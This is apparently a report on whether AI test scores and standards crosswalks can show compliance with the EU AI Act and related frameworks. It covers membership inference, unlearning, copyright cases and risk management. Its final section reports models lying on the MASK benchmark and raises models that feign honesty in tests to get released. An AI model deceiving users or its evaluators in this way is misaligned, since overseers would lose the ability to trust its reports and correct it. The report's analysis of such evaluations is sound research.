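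**NIST's framework and the ISO standard.** ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organizations manage their work on AI. The crosswalk on NIST's website from the AI RMF to this standard matches Measure 2.10 with four items: the process for assessing an AI system's impact (B.5.2), data for developing the system (B.7.2), acquisition of data (B.7.3), and alignment with the organization's other policies (B.2.3). It gives no relationship types, so each link is only a concept crosswalk. B.7.3, the item closest to Article 10, concerns how an organization acquires and selects its data, while Measure 2.10 concerns the system's privacy risk. A note that a purchased data set contains home addresses could belong under both, so the two probably intersect, but neither contains the other.

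**The ISO standard and the Act.** A file kept for B.7.3 that shows where each data set came from would help a provider meet the part of Article 10(2) on the origin of data. This may be the strongest link of the three, although it covers only one of the practices in that paragraph and leaves out the examination for bias.

| Link | Best classification | What the items share |
|---|---|---|
| Email address test to Measure 2.10 | Supports (example of), in part | Looking for private details in a model's answers |
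| Measure 2.10 to B.7.3 | Concept crosswalk; on a closer reading, intersects with | Noting privacy problems in acquired data |
| B.7.3 to Article 10(2) | Supports, in part | Records of where the data came from |

Each row has a different entry in the last column, so the chain has the same structure as the example with A, B and C. The provider did run a privacy test and keep the result, which counts toward Measure 2.10. But this is not evidence that the provider knows where its data came from, let alone that it examined the data for bias.

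The *AI RMF Crosswalk Tool*, a free website, offers mappings, labeled authoritative, of more than 71 requirements. It matches each NIST item with an "equivalent" ISO control and with articles of the AI Act, and lets users export the result for their compliance documentation. As Scarfone and colleagues use the term, equivalent items have the same meaning, but Measure 2.10 cannot have the same meaning as impact assessment, data acquisition and policy alignment all at once.

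#### Other routes through the same table

In the table on NIST's website, a security test is closer to data governance than a bias test is, even though Article 10 mentions bias explicitly. The table links the item on fairness and bias, Measure 2.11, only to assessments of the system's impact on individuals, groups and society, and to none of the five ISO items on data. The items on security and on transparency both link to B.7.2, which is one of those five. The table gives no reasons for these choices, though there may be good ones.

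A high accuracy score does not prove that data sets are relevant and representative, as Article 10(3) requires. A system can perform well on average after training on data that hardly include some groups, especially if the test set leaves out the same groups. But Measure 2.3, which covers measuring a system's performance in conditions similar to its actual use, is linked to B.7.4, on the quality of data. A vendor could present the score as evidence for Measure 2.3 and then use that link to claim that the data meet the requirement in Article 10(3).

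One entry, Map 2.3, is linked to all five ISO items on data. It concerns identifying and documenting considerations such as how an organization collects and selects data, whether the data are representative, and "construct validation". An organization can't satisfy it with a score, because it requires the written reasoning behind the data and the tests.

#### Errors in the links

A crosswalk can also contain simple errors. The table labels item B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and B.3.2 appears both as "AI roles and responsibilities" and as "Management review inputs". It also maps the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published standard. Microsoft supplied this crosswalk, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists it. NIST staff check that submissions reflect the AI RMF accurately, but a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other document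 or that either document fully covers the other. Keller and colleagues similarly warn that using the mappings in the cybersecurity catalog can assist with compliance but "does not demonstrate or certify" it.

Checking each link in a crosswalk from the opposite direction is a good way to find mistakes. In *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, Fabiano (2026) compiled cross-references among fourteen legal instruments surrounding the AI Act. For each link from one law to another, Fabiano reconstructed the relationship from the second law's side and checked it against both texts. This exposed six wrong article numbers, three inaccurate descriptions of a link's legal character, and one case in which two published descriptions of the same relationship disagreed. These errors come from Fabiano's own unfinished collection, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors other crosswalks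 contain, but they occurred in links that a specialist had made with care.

Crosswalks can still help with compliance. If a provider keeps a register of its data sources for the ISO standard, it may learn from a crosswalk that Article 10 covers the same subject. The provider can then give the register to an assessor, who compares it with the text of Article 10. The register is the evidence, and the assessor no longer needs the crosswalk after making that comparison. A benchmark score is different because it describes no practice that an assessor could compare with Article 10(2).

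### When the requirement concerns the product

Scarfone and colleagues list situations that suit a supportive mapping, including one in which test results are the evidence. In that situation, the developer of a cryptographic module, which is hardware or software that encrypts data, maps its test results to the requirements of FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for such modules.

This works because most of those requirements describe what the module must be or do. An approved encryption algorithm, for example, has one correct output for a given key and message. A laboratory can choose keys and messages at random, run them through the module and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A faulty module will almost never produce the correct outputs by chance, and it can't have stored them in advance because the laboratory has only just chosen the inputs. The likelihood ratio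 of a pass is therefore very high. Neither the test result nor this particular requirement depends on how the developer produced the code.

The link also needs no intermediate documents. The test and the requirement both apply to the module, and the standard defines a correct result. The email address test measures a model's answers, while Article 10 covers how a company handles data, and the Act does not define a correct score.

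FIPS 140-3 covers the development process as well as the product. Its section on life-cycle assurance includes requirements on how the developer tracks versions of the module and its documentation. Correct encryption is not evidence of good version control, so a careful mapping would use test results as evidence for the algorithm requirements and rely on records and inspection for the life-cycle requirements. The same division is possible for the AI Act. Accuracy tests are evidence for Article 15 much as laboratory results are evidence for FIPS 140-3's algorithm requirements, although Article 15 has no single correct answer to compare the results with.

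### A framework that links calibration to model documentation

In September 2026, Raza and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto published a framework for connecting scores with law. They evaluate AI systems along eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. They convert each benchmark result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and use a crosswalk to link the dimensions to provisions of the AI Act and its code of practice.

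The crosswalk links transparency to three duties in Article 53: writing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and publishing a summary of the training content. All three are process obligations. For language models, however, the metric listed under transparency is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The testers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

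ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 of them are correct, that group has an error of 20 percentage points. A low total error helps users decide when to rely on the model, but it is unrelated to whether the provider has published a summary of its training content. If the provider does not give outsiders access to the model's word probabilities, the framework marks calibration as not applicable, unless the testers ask the model to state its confidence.

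The link is less strange when judged by the dimension's definition instead of its metric. Raza and colleagues define transparency to include both calibration and the clarity of a model's documentation. Documentation overlaps with Article 53, but the metric measures calibration, so the chaining problem occurs here within a single framework.

The framework does ask for the right evidence under its governance principle, which says each model should come with its documentation, a summary of its training data, and its controls for access and incidents. One governance metric measures how complete these materials are. But the crosswalk links governance to the use of standardized evaluation protocols under Article 55 and to codes of practice, and puts the training summary in the transparency row. Moving the summary to the governance row would give readers a much better idea of where to look.

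The crosswalk makes a stronger link for safety, which it maps to the duty in Article 55 to evaluate models and test them adversarially. Running attacks such as those in HarmBench is part of performing that duty. The framework also requires an evidence package with the raw scores, settings and random seeds, and has independent evaluators repeat 2% of submissions. Both would help an assessor judge how the testing was done. The link for efficiency, which the crosswalk maps to the parts of the technical documentation on computing resources and energy use, is only partly supported. An energy measurement could go directly into that documentation, but the Act also requires the computing resources used in training, which testers cannot measure by running the finished model.

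Raza and colleagues state that their framework does not replace legal conformity assessment. They also place decisions made during training largely outside its scope, which is hard to reconcile with their crosswalk linking a score to the training summary. The crosswalk would be safer with a column for relationship types, which could mark the evaluation duty as *supports* and both calibration and the training summary as *no relationship*.

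### Standards that carry a presumption of conformity

A mapping can affect a company's legal position if a law gives it that effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The presumption applies only if the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and an authority can rebut it with evidence that the system or model does not meet those requirements.

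The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), appeared in 2026. It sets requirements for the quality management system of an organization that provides AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the reference.

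*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a statement by CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations behind EN 18286, links the standard especially to Article 17. Any presumption of conformity therefore covers the provider's quality management system, not the accuracy of a particular product. Other standards planned for the same series cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Article 17 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has yet had to accept or rebut the presumption when enforcing that article.

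A benchmark score does little to help a provider gain this presumption of conformity. EN 18286 covers governance, control of the system's life cycle and documentation, so a provider uses evidence of how its organization works to show that it meets the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, carries no presumption of conformity under the Act. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act's purposes. A crosswalk showing that the two standards overlap heavily would not give ISO/IEC 42001 the presumption, because Article 40 attaches it only to standards listed in the Official Journal. A company with an ISO certificate may already have done much of the work for EN 18286, but it would still have to meet the remaining requirements.

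The Act contains two narrower presumptions in Article 42. A high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Fabiano uses this provision to show why a bare cross-reference can mislead, because other EU product laws refer to the same certification framework with different legal effects. Under the second presumption, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting in which people will use it is presumed to comply with the part of Article 10 on suitability for that setting. To benefit, the provider has to establish that its data reflect the setting, which a test of the system's answers would not do.

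### Defenses in American state laws

Some U.S. state laws let defendants use the NIST framework as part of a defense. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as enacted in 2025, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including through testing, adversarial or otherwise, or an internal review process. Internal review qualifies only if the defendant also substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile of the AI RMF or another recognized risk management framework.

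The Texas defense requires the company to have found the violation, so a test helps if the system failed it, and a high score is of no use. A company that relies on internal review has to show that it substantially complied with a framework made up mostly of activities, so it needs evidence that it carried out those activities. If a court accepts ISO/IEC 42001 as a recognized framework in its own right, the company doesn't need a crosswalk from that standard to NIST's profile.

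Colorado's law on high-risk AI, as enacted in 2024, was stricter. To use the defense, a company had to discover the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and then cure it. It also had to comply with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, a framework designated by the attorney general, or another recognized framework that was substantially equivalent to the law's requirements or more stringent. A crosswalk could have helped a company argue that its framework was equivalent if it classified its links, since a list of related items does not establish equivalence. The company bore the burden of proof. Colorado's legislature has since amended the law, so the 2024 wording of the defense may be out of date.

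## Data governance and what a model's outputs reveal about its training data

"Data governance" covers several questions about a data set, and a model's outputs reveal more about some than others. Article 10 of the AI Act concerns where the data came from, whether they were examined for bias and whether they are representative. The copyright duty in Article 53 raises the question of whether the company obtained its data lawfully. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, so a company may also have to show that it honored deletion requests.

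| Question | What an output test could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | That the training data very probably included a certain text, if the model recites a long passage of it | Which copy of the text the company used, and the origin of everything the model does not recite |
| Did the company obtain the data lawfully? | That the company trained on a work, which matters if it had no right to do so | Whether it bought, licensed or pirated its copy |
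| Did anyone examine the data for bias? | A large bias in the answers, which suggests that nobody looked or nobody acted | Whether anyone looked, if the answers are even-handed |
| Are the data representative? | Poor results for one group, which may be due to a lack of examples | What the data set actually contains |
| Did the company honor deletion requests? | That the model still recites a record it should have lost | Whether the company removed the record from its files and retrained the model |

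Researchers have two main ways of looking for particular training data in a model's behavior, memorization tests and membership inference.

### Memorization tests

In a memorization test, such as COMPL-AI's test with copyrighted books, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. The choice of passage matters, because a model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" reveals nothing about its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rules of thumb. The reproduced text should be long (about 50 tokens, or two to three sentences) and hard to predict, and the prompt should be short or look random. One of the paper's examples is the opening of a New York Times article about a Russian military intelligence unit, which ChatGPT continued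 in the newspaper's own words. A reporter could have finished that sentence in many other ways, so coincidence is a very poor explanation.

A match between a model's output and a text is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. The lack of a match is weak evidence that it was absent, because models reproduce only some of what they were trained on. They are most likely to memorize texts that appear many times on the web, and a filter can keep even those out of the output. A perfect match also doesn't show where the text came from, because the words are the same in a licensed e-book and a pirated one.

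### Membership inference

Membership inference uses statistics to try to tell whether a given item was in a model's training data, even if the model never reproduces it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested it on classifiers, including some trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. They trained a second model to recognize how a classifier's predictions on its own training records differ from its predictions on other records. One of their data sets came from hospital discharges, and just learning that someone's record was included could reveal private information.

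For a language model, the simplest version uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

ℓ(x) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens (words or parts of words) of text x, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Higher probabilities give a lower loss. Training reduces the loss on the training examples. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains that examples with a low loss are therefore more likely, on average, to have been in the training data. The tester picks a threshold and classifies every text with a loss below it as a member of the training data.

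This method can mistake predictable text for training data. A standard copyright notice has a low loss in almost any model, whether or not that exact copy was in the data. To correct for this, researchers train "shadow" models, some with the text and some without it, and compare the losses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a news article has a loss of 2.0 in the model under investigation. If shadow models trained on the article average 1.9 and the others average 2.6, the article was probably in the training data. If the others also average 2.0, the article's loss is not evidence that the company used it. The comparison is a likelihood ratio for a single item, and it requires models that were not trained on that item.

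### The missing comparison model

Zhang and colleagues argue that this dependence prevents membership inference from proving anything about a typical commercial model. A newspaper that accuses a company of using its article has to show that its test rarely accuses an innocent company. It needs a low false-positive rate:

FPR = P(the test flags x | the model was trained without x)

In a laboratory, researchers can estimate this rate by training many models without x and counting how often the test flags x. The newspaper can't do this because it doesn't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the company trained the model. Even if it did, training new large models would be too expensive.

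Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing models, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of them. One is to run the test on articles the newspaper published after the company finished collecting data. The model can't have trained on these, so any flag is a false positive. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them less well than older articles. A low false positive rate on newer articles is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on older ones.

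Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date makes the two groups more alike, but it also limits the test to a narrow window, and companies' stated cutoff dates are not always accurate. A company may have copied the newspaper's site a year before its stated cutoff. None of the articles chosen for the test would then be in the training data, even if thousands of older ones were.

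An author might instead test whether a model predicts the published version of a text better than unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues respond with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, so the books could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. A company then trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages, with every excerpt from the novels removed. The model will still predict the text better with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because many web pages discuss Harry Potter. Publishing the book changed the rest of the training data, so the drafts are no longer a fair comparison.

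The argument applies mainly to outsiders. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference as a way to evaluate privacy protections when the tester controls the training data and can retrain the model. A provider is closer to that position than a newspaper is. But an official with access to the training data could search them directly for the article.

#### Three proofs that do work

Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions. In one, the owner of a website adds a "canary", a meaningless string drawn at random from a large set of possible strings, before anyone collects the page. The owner later measures the model's loss on every string in the set and ranks them. If the model was not trained on the canary, its rank is a matter of luck:

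FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest rank that the owner will accept as proof. With 1,000 strings, a place in the top ten gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Nobody has to train another model, because the owner's random choice supplies the comparison. The string must be meaningless and hidden from readers, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

Another exception is a watermark, a slight preference for certain words that the owner builds into a text before publishing it. A model trained on such text picks up traces of the preference, and researchers can detect them with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Like a canary, a watermark can't help with a book that was published without one.

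The remaining exception is verbatim extraction, which a successful memorization test achieves. Zhang and colleagues estimate its false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts and a trillion continuations are plausible, the rate is about one in a billion. They concede that nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly. The formula also assumes that all of them are about equally likely, which would not be true of a proverb, for example.

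All three methods can show that a text was in the training data. A provider trying to demonstrate compliance usually needs to show that something was absent, and neither a canary with a mediocre rank nor a passage the model can't continue establishes that.

### Bartz v. Anthropic: seven million pirated books and no infringing outputs

Even a reliable test of what a model was trained on would not settle whether the company obtained it lawfully. In August 2024, the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for copying their books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic built up its collection:

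| Date | What Anthropic acquired |
|---|---|
| January or February 2021 | Books3, an online library of 196,640 pirated books |
| June 2021 | At least five million pirated copies from Library Genesis |
| July 2022 | At least two million pirated copies from the Pirate Library Mirror |
| From spring 2024 | Millions of printed books, which it bought, cut apart and scanned |

Anthropic stored the books in a central library that it planned to keep forever. Its engineers copied selected parts of the library to train different models. For legal reasons, the company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, but it kept them.

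The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic used software to filter users' requests and Claude's answers. For the purposes of the ruling, Judge William Alsup accepted the authors' claim that the models themselves had memorized the books almost word for word. A tester using the public service would have seen no sign of this memorization, but one with access to the unfiltered models might have.

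In June 2025, Alsup ruled separately on whether three uses of the books were "fair use", meaning copying that American law allows without permission. The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarizes the four factors the court weighed for each use.

| Use | Fair use? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Training the models | Yes | The purpose was highly transformative, and no copies reached the public |
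| Scanning purchased books | Yes | A digital copy replaced a printed one, and Anthropic did not distribute it |
| Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library | No | Anthropic had no right to the copies, and allowing such conduct would destroy the market for books |

An output test would have missed the conduct in the last row, the downloading and permanent storage of pirated books. Some of those books may never have been used for training, so they could not have affected what a model writes. The others could have affected the model, but their influence would not reveal where Anthropic got them. Anthropic later bought and scanned all of the plaintiffs' books that it had pirated, so if Claude had recited a chapter of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, nobody could have told from the text whether it came from Library Genesis or a used paperback.

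At most, an output test could have detected training on the authors' books, and the court found that training lawful. Claude 3 Opus was one of the models that scored 0.99 or 1.00 for data governance on COMPL-AI in 2024.

The evidence about the library came from internal messages, the downloaded files and their catalogs, and testimony. Even this record had gaps. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet of the data mixtures used for different models and then took it back, and the parties were still arguing about it when Judge Alsup ruled. Because Anthropic had to justify its copying, he held such gaps against the company.

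Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the claims over pirated books (Fortune, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Rights holders had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). In August, law firms seeking a share of the legal fees appealed, as did a class member who objected to the payments and to the exclusion of books without registered copyrights.

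None of this establishes a breach of the AI Act. The court applied American copyright law, and the settlement came before any trial on the pirated copies. The duty in Article 53 to have a copyright policy began in August 2025, years after the downloads. A company that downloaded pirated copies in the past could have a sound policy now.

### GEMA v. OpenAI: outputs as evidence of infringement

A German court has accepted outputs as evidence in a case about training data. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA argued OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word when given simple requests. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), OpenAI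 replied that the output depended on what the user typed and did not come directly from stored training data.

On 11 November 2025 the court ruled largely in GEMA's favor, though it dismissed a further claim about lyrics that the chatbot had altered and attributed to the wrong people. The evidence fits Zhang and colleagues' third exception, because a long and distinctive lyric is very unlikely to appear by chance after a simple request.

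Showing that the model could recite the lyrics also came close to proving the infringement itself. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found two acts of reproduction under copyright law, one when the model memorized the lyrics and another when the chatbot delivered them to a user. On this reasoning, a filter would prevent the copying in the chatbot's answers but not the copying inside the model. The court accepted that the exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to create a data set, but held that it does not cover training the model.

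GEMA's evidence was still limited to the songs it had tested. The court ordered OpenAI to disclose which data it had used for training, information GEMA could not have worked out from a chatbot's answers. The ruling also concerned copyright infringement, and a company can infringe a copyright despite having the kind of policy that Article 53 requires. The outcome may still change, since the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

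### Faults that only the data reveal

LAION-5B is a public data set of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the data set contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel's team compared digital fingerprints of the linked images with those of known abuse images, and outside organizations confirmed more than 1,000 cases. LAION, the German nonprofit that published the data set, withdrew it and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version.

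Testing an image generator would have been a poor way to find this fault, because a model may produce such an image by combining what it learned from lawful pictures of adults and of children, or refuse only because it has a good filter. In many countries, testers who succeeded in producing one would also commit a crime. Matching fingerprints avoids these problems because it examines the data set itself. Thiel could do it from outside only because LAION had made the links public. Most companies keep their training data private, so a similar fault could remain hidden unless the company or a regulator looked for it.

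Assessing bias and representativeness also requires inspecting the data. An analyst can count how many records in a recruitment data set belong to people over 50. If the trained model does badly on older applicants, a shortage of examples is only one possible cause. Their records might contain more errors, or the developer might have chosen a training method that favors accuracy for the largest group. Good results for older applicants don't prove that the data is representative either, because the developer might have started from a general model that already handled their CVs well.

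### Deletion requests and machine unlearning

Suppose a patient asks a medical software company to delete her record, which it has used to train a model. The company could delete the file and leave the model alone. It could retrain the model without the record (exact unlearning) or adjust the existing model to resemble a retrained one (approximate unlearning). Or it could just block questions that contain her name. If she then asks the model about herself and it reveals nothing, the company could have done any of these things, or the model may never have memorized her record.

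Even inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, may not establish which data it was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different data sets can produce the same weights.

Their argument starts from the way developers usually train neural networks. At each step, the computer takes a batch of b examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change:

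new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

Here gᵢ is the change indicated by example i (its gradient) and η sets the size of the step. The examples affect the weights only through their average gradient, so with a single weight, a batch with gradients of 2 and 4 has the same effect as a batch with gradients of 1 and 5. For each step that used the patient's record, a developer may be able to find a substitute batch that excludes it and has the same average gradient. If the developer can do this for every such step, they can produce a training log that omits her record but leads to the same final model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

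Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. The probability that a batch's average differs from the overall mean by ε or more is at most

σ² / (bε²)

where σ² measures how much the effects of individual examples vary. If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. With large enough batches, almost any two would move the weights by nearly the same amount.

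The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The training method averages over batches, as the standard method (minibatch stochastic gradient descent) does.
- The examples in both data sets are independent random draws from the same population.
- The developer can choose the batch size freely and keep drawing new examples without limit.
- The person checking the log tolerates some small error, since computers round numbers slightly differently.

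Under these conditions, almost any data set is part of some larger one that the developer could replace with entirely different data. This doesn't mean a developer could hide any given record in any real model. Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small scale, with a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they could replace a batch containing a particular image and change the resulting weights by only about 10⁻⁶.

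They conclude that whether a company has unlearned an item depends on the procedure it followed, so an auditor has to examine the procedure. The final weights are not enough, and they think a training log that the company could have forged is not enough either.

#### Replies to the forging argument

Later researchers have defended training logs. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated training steps for several types of network, trained on tables, images and text, and measured how much the weights differed because of rounding and differences between computers. The errors left by existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than these harmless differences. An auditor who has the log and knows how large the harmless differences are could therefore repeat a step and detect the substitution. Suliman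 and colleagues also conjecture that finding a perfect substitute made of valid examples may be computationally infeasible, even for quite simple models.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports the replies to Thudi and colleagues with a mathematical analysis of the limits of forging, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning designed to resist two known forging methods. If these replies are right, an honest log is better evidence than Thudi and colleagues thought. The patient still learns no more by questioning the model, because an auditor needs the saved weights and the batches from each step to check the log.

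*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) changes the definition of unlearning from a comparison with a retrained model, which auditors generally can't check, to a statistical condition on the model's outputs, which they can. This would turn unlearning into an outcome obligation. A test could then show that the outputs no longer depended on the information in question, which may be what the patient cares about most, but it would not show that the company had deleted her file.

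### When a provider claims that its model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a provider has a lot to gain from showing that its model contains no personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, explains how authorities should assess such a claim. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the provider or by someone else.

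Anonymity in this sense is a property of the model, so attacks on the model are natural evidence. But according to the EDPB, passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The opinion therefore combines these tests with other evidence:

| Evidence | What authorities should look at |
|---|---|
| Design | How the provider chose its sources, removed personal data before training and protected privacy during training |
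| Analysis | Audits of the chosen measures, including reports of code reviews |
| Attack tests | The scope, frequency, quantity and quality of tests such as membership inference and attempts to make the model recite training data |
| Documentation | Risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, the measures taken for each data source, and who ran the tests, when and how |

No item on the list is conclusive alone, and authorities can adjust the amount of testing they expect. A model that anyone can download needs to withstand a wider range of attacks than one only a company's employees can use. According to the opinion, measures applied to a model's outputs may also make it harder to get personal data through queries but not reduce the risk from someone with direct access to the model.

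The EDPB cites Zhang and colleagues' paper in a footnote but still includes membership inference among the attacks to test for. These positions are compatible because Zhang and colleagues object to using a positive result as proof that a company trained on a particular item. A provider that tests its own model already knows what was in the training data and wants to find out how much an attacker could learn.

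If an authority can't confirm, after considering the documentation, that a provider took effective measures to make its model anonymous, it may conclude that the provider has breached its duty of accountability under Article 5(2) of the GDPR. A provider with missing documentation could face this finding even if its model had resisted every attack anyone had tried.

The opinion also treats whether a model is anonymous separately from whether its training was lawful. Suppose a company trains a model on personal data it had no right to use, then makes the model anonymous. According to the EDPB, if the model's later operation involved no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to it and the unlawful training should not affect it. The training itself would remain unlawful, so an authority could still take action over it.

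## Risk management and the steps that test results cannot show

Articles 9 and 55 of the AI Act both require providers to manage risks. Providers normally use test scores to help estimate risks and choose measures against them. But risk management consists largely of decisions, such as which dangers to look for and whether to delay a release, and a finished model contains no record of them. Test scores are therefore weak evidence that a provider took the other steps in managing risks.

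### Six steps

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice. It starts with identifying and analyzing risks, then covers how to decide whether they are acceptable, which safety and security measures to take, and how effective those measures are. A slightly finer division gives six steps:

| Step | What a test can contribute | What the provider would still have to show |
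|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | An unexpected answer may reveal a risk that nobody had listed | How widely it searched |
| Estimate risks | How often the model misbehaves under test conditions | How many people the risk affects and how serious the harm would be |
| Choose measures | Whether a measure changes the model's behavior | Which alternatives it considered and why it accepted the remaining risk |
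| Confirm that the measures are in force | Whether a filter works when someone tries to get past it | Whether staff and software followed the rules during training |
| Decide on release | Some of the facts available to the people deciding | Who decided, on what evidence and despite what objections |
| Monitor and revise | Whether a later version behaves differently | Whether anyone read the complaints and changed the plan |

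Even estimating a risk takes more than a test result. Suppose that a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no such advice. If the model has a million conversations a day with the public, it gives dangerous advice about 100 times a day, but at a clinic with 100 conversations a day, it does so about once in 100 days. The test result would be the same in both cases, so the provider also needs to know how many conversations the model will have.

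In the framework it put into effect on 30 June, xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, treats model evaluation as one of five activities in analyzing a risk. The others are gathering information that does not depend on the model (from incident databases or expert interviews, for example), modeling how harm could occur, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. A good evaluation result does not show that xAI carried out the other four.

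The framework is a plan, so it does not show this either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses such plans against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established practice in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A high rating would mean that a company had committed to sound risk management, but an assessor would still need records to find out whether it had kept that commitment.

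### Choosing measures: xAI's dishonesty threshold

A provider needs a rule for deciding whether its measures have reduced a risk enough. The Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) dated 20 August covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. For this risk, xAI's criterion for deploying a model was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

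MASK is a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. As xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) explains, the tester first puts the model in a situation that gives it an incentive to lie, then asks about the same subject in a separate, neutral conversation to find out what it believes, and compares the answers. In an item that the LessWrong post reproduces, the model has to act as a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist and no in the neutral conversation, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is

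P(lie) = questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it / all questions

Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a lie rate below 50% does not mean that the model was honest most of the time. According to the post, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions, was honest on 14%, and evaded or had no real belief on the rest. A model that lied on 49% of the questions and evaded the other 51% would meet xAI's criterion without giving any honest answers.

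#### The criticism and a breach within a week

The post's main objection is that MASK has little to do with loss of control. The benchmark measures whether a model will say something false because its instructions favor a certain message. Loss of control mainly concerns models that pursue their own goals, and such a model might behave honestly in tests to get released. The post also calls the 50% threshold far too lenient and predicts that the score would become less meaningful if xAI trained its models to score better.

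Outsiders could at least check whether xAI followed the criterion. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (26 August 2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model. xAI released the model anyway, explaining that the result did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. That may have been reasonable, but the criterion contained no exception for programming models.

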